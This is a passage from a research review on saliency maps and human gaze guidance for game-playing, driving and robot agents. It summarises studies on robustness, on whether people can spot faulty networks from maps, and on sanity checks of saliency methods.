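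They displayed the player's previous action on the screen as a misleading cue, much like the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' driving example. Gaze guidance raised scores by an average of 13% in the normal games and 27% in the games with this cue. Averaged over the 15 games, the cue lowered the scores of ordinary copying networks by about 30% and those of gaze-guided networks by about 22%, so guidance prevented part of the loss. A method that hides randomly chosen objects during training, without using gaze, also raised scores by 13% in the normal games, but by only 11% in the games with the cue.

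This is good evidence that gaze can steer a network away from a shortcut, at least when the shortcut occupies its own part of the screen and people ignore it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for shortcuts in time, such as repeating the last action because actions usually change slowly. In simulated driving, gaze guidance improved results by 8.2% on routes from the training recordings and 8.5% on routes with new weather and lighting. If gaze guidance mainly protected against changed conditions, the improvement should be clearly larger on the routes with new weather and lighting. The comparison is rough, though, because they trained only one network per method.

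In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 people driving in virtual reality, trained a model to predict their gaze, and used that model to guide the attention of driving agents that learn by trial and error. The agents learned to make left turns in one simulated town, for example, and were tested in another with different junctions. They report that guided agents were more robust in the new towns. They also surveyed 80 people, who found the agents' attention and decisions easier to understand than those of existing systems. As with the liquid networks, sensible attention and better generalisation went together, but this doesn't show that one could pick out robust agents by looking at their attention.

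*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results for robots. Twenty people recorded 12,000 demonstrations by operating a robot through its cameras while a tracker recorded where on the screen they looked. The researchers then trained π0.5, a successor to the π0 robot network, with a penalty for attention that differed from the operators' gaze. They tested it on 18 real tasks, each with 50 standard trials and 50 in which they moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractions.

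| | Standard scenes | Changed scenes | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gaze | 55.8% | 40.3% | 0.72 |
| With gaze | 66.8% | 50.3% | 0.75 |

Using human gaze raised the robots' success rate by 11 percentage points in standard scenes and 10 in changed ones. The robots got better at the tasks in general, but changing the scene still lowered their success rate by about as much as before. Someone who saw only the results from changed scenes might wrongly conclude that human-like attention had made the robots more robust.

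Pani and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from human gaze in particular. The table gives average success on six of the tasks, with standard and changed scenes combined.

| What training pushed attention towards | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 59.5% |
| All parts of the picture equally | 49.5% |
| The centre of the picture | 55.5% |
| Gaze as estimated by a program | 67.2% |
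| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Recorded gaze, with 10 times the penalty | 58.0% |
| Recorded gaze, with 10,000 times the penalty | 38.0% |

Recorded gaze gave the best results, so shaping attention in just any way doesn't explain the benefit. But increasing the penalty for departing from that gaze removed the benefit and then seriously harmed performance. Pani and colleagues don't report how closely attention matched gaze in each version. If a larger penalty produced a closer match, as one would expect, the robots that attended most like people performed worst.

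A possible reason is that people and networks need different information from an image. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compared gaze recorded while people demonstrated pick-and-place tasks in different ways. Robots trained with gaze from natural demonstrations performed best, including under changed conditions. Those trained with gaze from people using a leader-follower device, which makes the robot copy a second arm's movements, performed worst. Some kinds of gaze data gave worse results than using no gaze data. The study suggests that people controlling a robot spend time watching its gripper, whose position the robot's own sensors already measure, and less time looking at the goal of the task. Because gaze varies with how people demonstrate even a single task, it is not a fixed standard for where networks should look.

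Gaze guidance has also helped on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated robot tasks. Pani and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 57.9% to 69.6%, and *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports gains too.

### Guidance from the agent's own maps

An agent can learn to ignore backgrounds without any human example. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, used the agent's own saliency maps. Their agents estimate the value Q of taking action *a* when the screen shows *s*. During training, a program finds the pixels that most affect this estimate and makes a mask M that keeps them and blacks out the rest. The training then adds two demands:

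1. **Consistency.** The agent should give the same estimate when it receives only the masked picture. The penalty is the average of (Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s* × M, *a*))².
2. **Prediction.** When the program blends the picture with a random photograph, the agent should still be able to work out the mask for the original picture.

The consistency penalty makes the agent rely on fewer pixels, and the prediction task makes it find the same pixels against any background. Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, always with the same background. They then replaced the background with video, and in a harder test removed the ground and shadows as well. These are the average rewards:

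| Version | Training background | New background | New background, no ground or shadows | Robustness ratio, hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 543 | 321 | 126 | 0.23 |
| Consistency only | 781 | 647 | 362 | 0.46 |
| Prediction only | 940 | 789 | 375 | 0.40 |
| Both | 938 | 906 | 747 | 0.80 |

The best of four rival methods averaged 836 with the new background and 468 in the hardest test. The two versions in the last two rows did equally well with the training background, but the one with both demands earned twice as much in the hardest test. The consistency penalty also produced sharper maps in the pictures. A viewer who preferred the sharper map would have chosen the better agent, while the score with the training background would not have shown which was better.

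However, the result supports a narrower claim than that human-like attention helps agents generalise. The agents did well because they relied on a small set of pixels and could find it again when the background changed. In these tasks those pixels showed the moving figure, which a person would also watch, but the method doesn't require this. Bertoin and colleagues assume that the agent's early maps are reasonably good. If those maps highlighted a shortcut, the consistency penalty would make the agent depend on it more. The researchers acknowledge that using such maps reflects an "anthropomorphic point of view" of how an agent should see.

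### Predicting accuracy when ordinary accuracy is known

Most of these experiments change how a network trains and then measure the result. Someone inspecting a finished network, by contrast, already knows its accuracy on ordinary held-out examples and wants to know whether its maps improve predictions of its success in new situations. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) tested this directly, though with networks that answer questions about still images.

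They first trained networks with labels marking the important objects in each picture. Some labels came from people, who had uncovered the parts of a blurred picture they needed to answer the question, and others came from the known contents of the scene. They also trained the networks to answer correctly from the important objects alone, be unsure when shown only the unimportant ones, ignore changes to the unimportant ones, and have saliency maps that agree with the labels. To create the distribution shift, they divided the questions by their opening words, so that question types common in training were rare in the test, and the reverse.

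One network had the following results on a set of computer-drawn scenes. Agreement is the rank correlation between the map and the labels.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of questions | Accuracy, shifted questions | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Map should agree with labels | 72.0% | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| Important objects should be enough | 71.9% | 40.9% | 0.16 |
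| All four demands | 72.8% | 43.8% | 0.23 |

With random labels in place of the real ones, accuracy on shifted questions fell to 33.3%, so the gain came from the information in the labels. A stronger network gained much less, going from 73.8% to 74.8%. Surprisingly, training with all four demands (last column) gave the best accuracy under the shift, but the maps agreed with the labels less than those of the ordinary network. Teaching a network what matters can therefore improve it without making its maps look more human.

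Ying and colleagues then tried to predict how accurately each of 100 such networks would answer shifted questions, using measurements on ordinary ones. They fitted a formula to 90 of the networks, used it to predict the accuracy of the other ten, and repeated this 10,000 times with different splits. If the maps held useful information beyond accuracy on ordinary questions, including them should have improved the predictions.

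| Measurements used | Correlation with accuracy under the shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.863 |
| Ordinary accuracy, plus plausibility and faithfulness of the maps | 0.861 |
| Ordinary accuracy, plus three tests of relying on the right objects | 0.852 |
| Ordinary accuracy, plus the network's average confidence | 0.907 |

Neither the maps nor the tests of whether a network relied on the right objects helped predict success in new situations. The tests measured whether the network could answer from the important objects alone, whether its answers stayed the same when other objects changed, and whether its confidence was low without the important ones. The best test, used without ordinary accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.33 with success in new situations. Average confidence did help, but not for the stronger network.

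This seems to conflict with the finding that training maps to agree with the labels raised accuracy under the shift by nearly five points and ordinary accuracy by less than one. But other kinds of training produced similar gains while making the maps agree less with the labels. So when networks have been trained in different ways, a human-like map may be a better indicator of how a network was trained than of how accurate it will be in new situations.

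Maps were more useful for judging single answers. Across 4 million answers, Ying and colleagues found that when a map was among the most faithful, the answer was right about 90% of the time if the map agreed perfectly with the labels and about 12.5% of the time if it disagreed completely. For the least faithful maps, agreement made almost no difference. A viewer who judges a map by its plausibility alone can't tell which of these cases applies.

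These experiments changed the mix of questions but not the look of the scenes, and the networks received pictures already divided into objects. A video network facing new backgrounds might give a different result. None of the gaze studies on games, driving or robots made the same calculation. Pani and colleagues had much of what it requires, because they tested seven versions of a robot network on the same six tasks. The missing step is to measure how closely each version's attention matches human gaze in standard scenes, and to check whether this improves predictions of its success in changed ones.

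## Can people tell from a saliency video which network will fail?

Most of the comparisons between maps and performance so far used formulas. A person watching a saliency video might miss faults that a formula would catch, or notice others that it doesn't measure. Greydanus and colleagues tested people's judgement by giving one of two Breakout agents a hidden fault and asking which agent was more robust.

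### Hint pixels in Breakout

Both agents learned by copying the moves of a strong "expert" agent. Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels to the top of every frame. One agent saw pixels that encoded the expert's most likely move, while the control agent saw pixels with random values. The first agent could therefore succeed by reading the move from the pixels, but the control agent had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames of training, both scored at least as well as people do, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

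They then showed 31 students videos of both agents, first without saliency maps and then with them. The student counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Chose the control agent (correct) | Chose the hint-reading agent | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 35.5% (11 students) | 48.4% (15) | 16.1% (5) |
| Video with saliency | 58.1% (18 students) | 25.8% (8) | 16.1% (5) |

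Seven more students chose the control agent, the correct answer, with the maps than without them, but 13 of the 31 still didn't choose it. The paper doesn't report how many students switched in each direction, which affects how strong the evidence is. If seven switched to the right answer and none switched away, a change that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 64 times. If ten switched to it and three switched away, it would happen about once in 11 times.

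The order of viewing is a bigger problem, because every student saw the maps second, after watching the same clips and answering the same question. Some may have improved because they watched twice, or because being asked again made them think their first answer was wrong. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much of the gain came from the maps.

The planted cue was also very conspicuous, and easier to recognise as irrelevant than most real shortcuts. It stayed in one place at the top of the screen and had no role in Breakout. Students who changed their minds generally explained that the first agent was attending to "the green dots".

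Even so, at least three students noticed the cue without concluding that the agent was fragile. After seeing the maps, 21 students said the hint-reading agent mainly used the hint pixels, but only 18 chose the control agent as more robust. They may have had some reason for doubt, since the agent's map also highlighted the ball in some frames. Greydanus and colleagues don't report how the agents played once the hints were gone, so the "correct" answer is based on how they trained the agents, not on a measured failure.

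### A fault inferred from the map in Pong

In Pong, the same researchers used saliency maps to infer a fault that nobody had planted. Their agent often won with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent could not return. After watching it play, they at first thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle until after the kill shot, when the highlighting moved to the ball. They concluded from this that the agent had overfitted to one predictable opponent.

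This is closer to how researchers inspect a network in practice, but the evidence is weaker. In Breakout, the researchers knew about the fault before they drew the map. In Pong, they had no sound agent for comparison and didn't report testing the agent against a different opponent. A viewer who didn't know how predictable the game was might also have approved of the Pong map, because it makes sense for an agent to use its own paddle. Such untested readings are common. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a 2019 survey of saliency maps for game-playing agents, found further experimental evidence for only three of 46 claims.

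### Choosing between agents without an obvious cue

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, asked people to compare agents whose maps contained nothing as obvious as hint pixels. They trained three agents to play Pacman with different rewards. One was rewarded for the normal score, one only for eating power pills, and one for the normal score with a large penalty for being caught by a ghost. They showed 133 people, recruited online, short videos of two agents at a time and asked which agent they would like to play on their behalf. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average score.

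Each person saw videos either with or without saliency maps, which avoids the order problem in the Breakout study. Some videos showed typical moments of play, while others showed varied moments at which the choice of action mattered most.

Saliency maps made no significant difference to how often people chose the better agent, although there was a positive trend when the videos showed typical moments. Without maps, people who saw important moments did significantly better than those who saw typical ones. Choosing which moments to show may therefore help people judge an agent from a few minutes of video more than adding maps would.

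Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their choices. One didn't know whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area. In Breakout, there was a place that was obviously wrong for the map to highlight, but in Pacman a viewer has to work out how the highlighted objects fit into a long-term plan. Huber and colleagues also suspect that people struggle to follow highlights in a moving video, even with simplified maps and the option to pause. Their study tested whether people could identify the better player of a familiar game, so it doesn't show whether they could pick the agent that would cope best with a new game.

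Images other than saliency maps can sometimes help people find a hidden fault. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) trained two Space Invaders agents with almost equal scores, one of which could not see its own ship. Some of the other faults they tried were obvious from the agent's play. For example, an agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. The researchers told 60 participants that one agent had a malfunctioning sensor. Half saw altered game screens, generated to show what would have made each agent choose a different move. The other half saw similar screens from real games in which the agent had chosen a different move.

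*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the altered screens helped people identify the flawed agent, but also that the task was fairly easy. The ship never changed in the flawed agent's screens, while other objects changed often, so viewers only had to notice which object stayed the same.

### Guessing what an agent is trying to do

An agent may fail in a new situation because it has learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations reveal which goal an agent has learned. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which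 goal each agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People who saw the saliency map did no better than chance. For every goal, their most common answer was wrong, and they most often mistook the agent trying to lose a life for one eating dots. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, of which only 24% were right.

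The comparison is somewhat unfair to saliency maps. Each map was a still image that explained only the agent's next action, while the training video showed a stretch of behaviour that could make the goal fairly obvious. A full saliency video might have helped people more. But the result shows that people can be confident about a map that gave them no useful information. The earlier study *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that people could link saliency maps to the Pacman scenes they came from, which is much easier than working out the agent's goal.

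### Do people notice faults that nobody mentioned?

The question in the Breakout study implied that one agent was less robust, and participants in the Space Invaders study knew that one agent was faulty. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people knew that some event made a driving agent change its behaviour and had to identify that event. Someone inspecting a new network doesn't get this kind of warning. The most informative experiments on unexpected faults use still images, which are easier to inspect than video because nothing moves.

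In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of a warning. They trained image classifiers on pictures with a planted shortcut: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background that always appeared with one label. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other pictures made it switch its answer to that label more than 85% of the time.

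They then asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and gave the others no warning. These are the median ratings:

| What people saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
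|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The saliency maps raised some doubt. Without a warning, people who saw them gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only its predictions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the median was no lower with a warning. People clearly rejected the faulty network only when they had both a warning and concept scores. These scores measure how much a label depends on something the user has chosen to test for, so someone has to think of the tag before a score can show whether the label depends on it.

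Adebayo and colleagues also measured what the saliency maps highlighted, using classifiers that estimate age from X-rays of hands. They scored how closely each map matched the location of the planted cue, with 1 being a perfect match. Maps of faulty networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag, depending on the method, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. Maps of sound networks still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for the tag, although those networks did not rely on it. A viewer could therefore miss a network's reliance on the background or wrongly conclude that a sound network relies on the tag.

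*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. However, it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and a person may still miss a useful signal in a map.

### A shortcut that people did find

In a still-image study by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, people did work out a shortcut that they had not been told about. In each of three rounds, the 1,150 participants saw five pictures with a classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some people also saw saliency maps with the first five pictures, but nobody saw maps with the new ones, so the maps could help only if people learned a rule from them that they could apply later.

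In the first of three tasks, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it told apart two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to distinguish. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the average accuracy of people's predictions over the three rounds, calculated from the published results.

| What people saw with the examples | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
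|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of a picture. It helped significantly with the huskies and the leaves, while Grad-CAM helped significantly only with the huskies. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. The unrelated map shows that the gains didn't come just from having something extra to look at. Each person saw only one kind of map or none, so the results don't have the order problem of the Breakout study.

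Colin and colleagues think the maps failed for the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The maps' faithfulness, as measured by deletion, did not predict their usefulness. Video probably makes it harder to tell which property matters, because a heatmap also mixes appearance with movement.

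Differences between the tasks may explain why the husky result seems to conflict with that of Adebayo and colleagues. The classifier had misclassified half of the husky and wolf pictures that people saw, so they had plenty of evidence that it wasn't going by the animal. A network with a shortcut usually gets most of its held-out examples right, so a viewer who inspects a typical sample will see few such mistakes. The people in the husky study also had to predict particular answers, which may have made them look for a rule more actively than people asked for a general recommendation.

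### Believing explanations of wrong answers

Maps can also make a network's mistakes look convincing. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, ran 19 still-image studies with 50 people each. In some, people saw one prediction with an explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In others, they saw explanations for four possible labels and had to pick the correct label. The researchers hid the names of the labels so that people had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

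| | Birds | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Picked the right label of four when the network was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Picked the right label of four when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |

With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, people's judgements about the birds would have been correct only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. When the network was wrong, people picked the right label about as often as they would by guessing. Maps for correct predictions looked more convincing, but not enough for people to identify the failures reliably.

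Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a network without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk uses such as driving. Someone with these preferences could choose the less accurate of two networks because it came with maps, even if the maps didn't help them spot its mistakes.

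### Choosing between two classifiers

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked 42 people with some machine learning experience to compare two still-image classifiers. Both were meant to detect buses and trains, but one had been trained on pictures in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "bus or train". Participants saw 32 examples with both networks' predictions, then chose which network to deploy and judged which was more likely to be right about particular pictures.

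Some people saw maps only with the examples, and others saw them with the questions too. The researchers used two real methods and an artificial "oracle" map, designed so that the difference between the two networks' maps always pointed to the right answer. People without maps were right 67.8% of the time.

| Type of map | With the examples only | With the examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
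| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these results differed significantly from 67.8% after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. With about six people in each group, the study could have missed a useful benefit, so it is weak evidence that maps don't help. The oracle result is still surprising, because those maps contained the answer. About 42% of the people who saw them mentioned that one network mistook other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with 17% of those who saw no maps and 12.5% of those who saw real ones. Like some of the Breakout students, people who noticed the fault didn't always make the right choice.

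### When inspection helps

Viewers did best with the hint pixels and the husky backgrounds, where the shortcut was visible and occupied a separate part of the picture. A heatmap can distinguish such a cue from the features that should matter, but it does much worse with a subtle blur or a detail of a fox's ear. Some video shortcuts, such as repeating the last action, don't correspond to any part of the frame, so a viewer could study every heatmap and still miss them.

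It also helps to know what to look for. A map can highlight a shortcut only if the clip contains the cue, and a viewer who doesn't suspect the cue may never choose such a clip. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using maps to check a suspicion. The user should pick inputs that contain the suspected cue and draw the map for the label associated with it. Because maps can give false alarms, it would also be wise to remove the cue and see whether the network's answer changes.

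Saliency maps can be useful for explaining a known failure, which is easier than predicting one. Greydanus and colleagues had Ms. Pacman agents that played badly, and the maps showed that the agents were tracking the corridors they had cleared instead of the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agents were not penalised when a ghost caught them.

With a second network, viewers can compare an odd-looking map with another one. The Breakout students could see that one agent's map highlighted the hint pixels and the other's didn't, while the researchers studying Pong had only one agent. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically draw saliency maps for a single agent at a few moments and interpret them by eye, so they usually have no second agent's map to compare.

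## Do explanations read off saliency maps survive experimental tests?

A researcher with only one trained network can make a second for comparison by replacing the learned weights with random numbers. The copy has the same structure but has learned nothing. If a saliency method produces much the same map for both, the map cannot show what the first network learned from training. This comparison tests whether a map reflects what the network used. Testing whether a viewer has named the bright region correctly requires a separate experiment, in which the researcher changes the scene and records how the network responds.

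### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed this comparison and tried it on still-image classifiers. They randomised the layer nearest the output, then the next layer as well, and so on down to the input, measuring at each stage how closely the new map resembled the original. In a second check, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels does not depend on any real connection between pictures and labels.

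Plain gradient maps, which score each pixel by how quickly the output changes with it, passed both checks. Grad-CAM also passed, although by one measure of similarity its maps for a large photograph classifier stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from methods that failed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals and produces crisp outlines, failed most clearly. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network.

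Methods that multiply the gradient by the picture gave mixed results. Suppose a white digit (pixel value 1) stands on a black background (0). The product is 0 everywhere outside the digit, whatever the gradient is, so even a random network gets a digit-shaped map. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, became unrelated to the original signs almost at once. Someone looking only at the map's brightness would have missed this change.

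### How much the check proves

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defend the idea behind the check but dispute what failing it means. If a picture contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and even a good method will then produce similar maps. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation had clearly failed the check on ordinary pictures, but it passed on these, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained one.

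Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, add two objections. Maps of pure noise do very well, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. And a faithful map should partly survive the randomisation. They write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the lower layers, which keep their weights, and g is the upper layers, which get random ones. If φ ignores some part of the picture, then f ignores it too, whatever g does, so that part should stay dark in both maps. In their own tests, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient at finding regions whose removal changed the network's output, although the randomisation check ranks the two the other way round.

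These objections apply to using the check to rank methods, but not to using it to reject a map that doesn't depend on the network at all. Recent work treats the check the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections and uses the check as one diagnostic among several. It found that one method's maps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of an image classifier were given random weights.

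Methods that hide or blur parts of the input have a theoretical advantage in experimental tests of saliency maps, because they use only the network's outputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that they reliably pass these tests, though it covered still images and tabular data, not video. Results for agents are less consistent.

### A benchmark on Atari agents

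*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods, including the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, on agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 frames from each game. Most of the maps changed considerably as the layers were given random weights, but randomising only the output layer, which turns what the agent has detected into a choice of action, changed the blur maps little.

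The maps depended little on the output layer because of the saliency formula, not the blur. Greydanus and colleagues take half the sum of the squared changes in all the actions' scores. Suppose the agent scores three actions 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and takes the first. If blurring a patch lowers only the second score, to 0, the patch gets a saliency of 0.5, although the chosen action's score hasn't changed. Huber and colleagues instead counted only the change in the chosen action's score, which would give this patch a saliency of 0, and the maps became far more dependent on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference.

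A bright patch in the original kind of map is therefore better evidence that the agent detected something there than that the agent acted on it. The benchmark did not include Pong or agents with memory, so we can't tell from it whether the Pong map was misleading.

To test faithfulness, Huber and colleagues used insertion scores, uncovering about 1.2% of a hidden frame at a time. They hid pixels with either black or random values, and measured both the agent's estimate of how well the game would go and the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the situation's overall value. The table gives the average results for Ms. Pac-Man. Higher scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable. RISE hides many random combinations of regions, and SARFA counts a change only if it affects the chosen action in particular.

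| Output measured, and how pixels were hidden | Blur map | Black squares | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, black | 0.66 | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 0.15 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Value, random | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random | −0.03 | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

No method was best throughout. Maps made with black squares did very well when the test also hid pixels with black, but worse than a random map when it used random values. With grey squares the pattern reversed. The blur maps beat random maps in all eight comparisons with black, often narrowly, but lost five of the eight with random values. Results also varied widely between frames. Poor settings probably don't explain this, because Huber and colleagues had tuned each method on the same test. Such a map apparently shows which regions matter when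 the image is altered in one particular way, which may not be the way a viewer has in mind.

A saliency map also depends on which of the network's outputs it explains. SARFA's maps never highlighted the game's score in the frames the researchers looked at, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The score is a good guide to how well a game is going, but it need not affect the next move. Two maps of the same frame could therefore both be faithful and still lead readers to different conclusions about whether the agent "uses" the score.

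### From a bright region to a claim

Researchers usually interpret the bright regions of a saliency map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers and found, in 11 of them, 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps. In all 46, the researchers took the bright region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, including that the Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent, and tested none of the eight with a further experiment.

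The three claims that were tested experimentally show that a test can be simple. In one case, saliency maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating the pellet and continued with its usual moves. Other claims are hard to test. One paper claimed that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that this was false.

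Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every explanation read off a saliency map in the form "X is bright, so the agent has learned R, which results in behaviour B". X is something a person can point to on the screen, R is what the agent has supposedly learned to represent, and B is something it does over many frames. In the best-known claim about Breakout, that agents learn to aim at tunnels, X is the bricks, R is recognising a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball there.

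They then test the claim by changing the state of the game, such as the positions of the bricks, and having the game render the new picture. Blurring pixels produces a picture that the game could never show, so the network's response to it may mean little. Blurring may also leave the feature in the claim unchanged, since a slightly blurred tunnel is still a tunnel. Moving the whole wall sideways preserves the tunnel but changes nearly everything else about its pixels, so an agent that recognises tunnels should respond in the same way. A change to the game state can also alter too much, as when moving the player changes its distance from every enemy at once.

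### The tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues trained an agent on Breakout and found a frame in which the saliency map brightly highlighted the gap in the bricks, consistent with the claim about tunnels. When they shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel became dimmer on the map, and when they shifted them to the right, it became brighter. The paddle was on the right, so perhaps the agent responded only to tunnels it could easily reach. To check this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and mirrored the whole arrangement. The saliency pattern still did not follow the tunnel, whose brightness depended heavily on its position on the screen.

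This refutes the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are. But an agent that always digs on the same side may still have learned to aim at a gap there, which would be enough for ordinary games. The experiment also measured only the saliency map. To find out whether the agent aims at a shifted tunnel, one would have to let it play on and count how often the ball goes in.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

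In Amidar, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The agent's maps lit up the displayed score, often as brightly as the player's own figure. Since the game always unfolds in the same way, the score could tell the agent how far along its usual route it was, rather like a clock. Atrey and colleagues tested this by tampering with the displayed number in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
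- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. Tampering made the agent earn less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the kind of tampering. But the score's brightness on the saliency map followed nearly the same course as in the untouched game. Across the three types of map they tried, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between −0.10 and 0.29.

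The saliency maps correctly showed that the score mattered, since altering it harmed the agent's play, but they barely indicated which alteration would do the most harm. Someone monitoring the agent by its map would have seen nothing unusual while it was failing.

The other claim about Amidar came from watching the saliency maps in motion. Enemies seemed to light up as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to detect nearby enemies in order to avoid them. The table shows the correlation between each enemy's brightness on the map and its distance from the player, first in 1,000 frames of ordinary play and then when the researchers moved the enemy themselves. A negative correlation means that nearer enemies were brighter. Object maps measure the effect of hiding a whole object, and blur maps use the method of Greydanus and colleagues.

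| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
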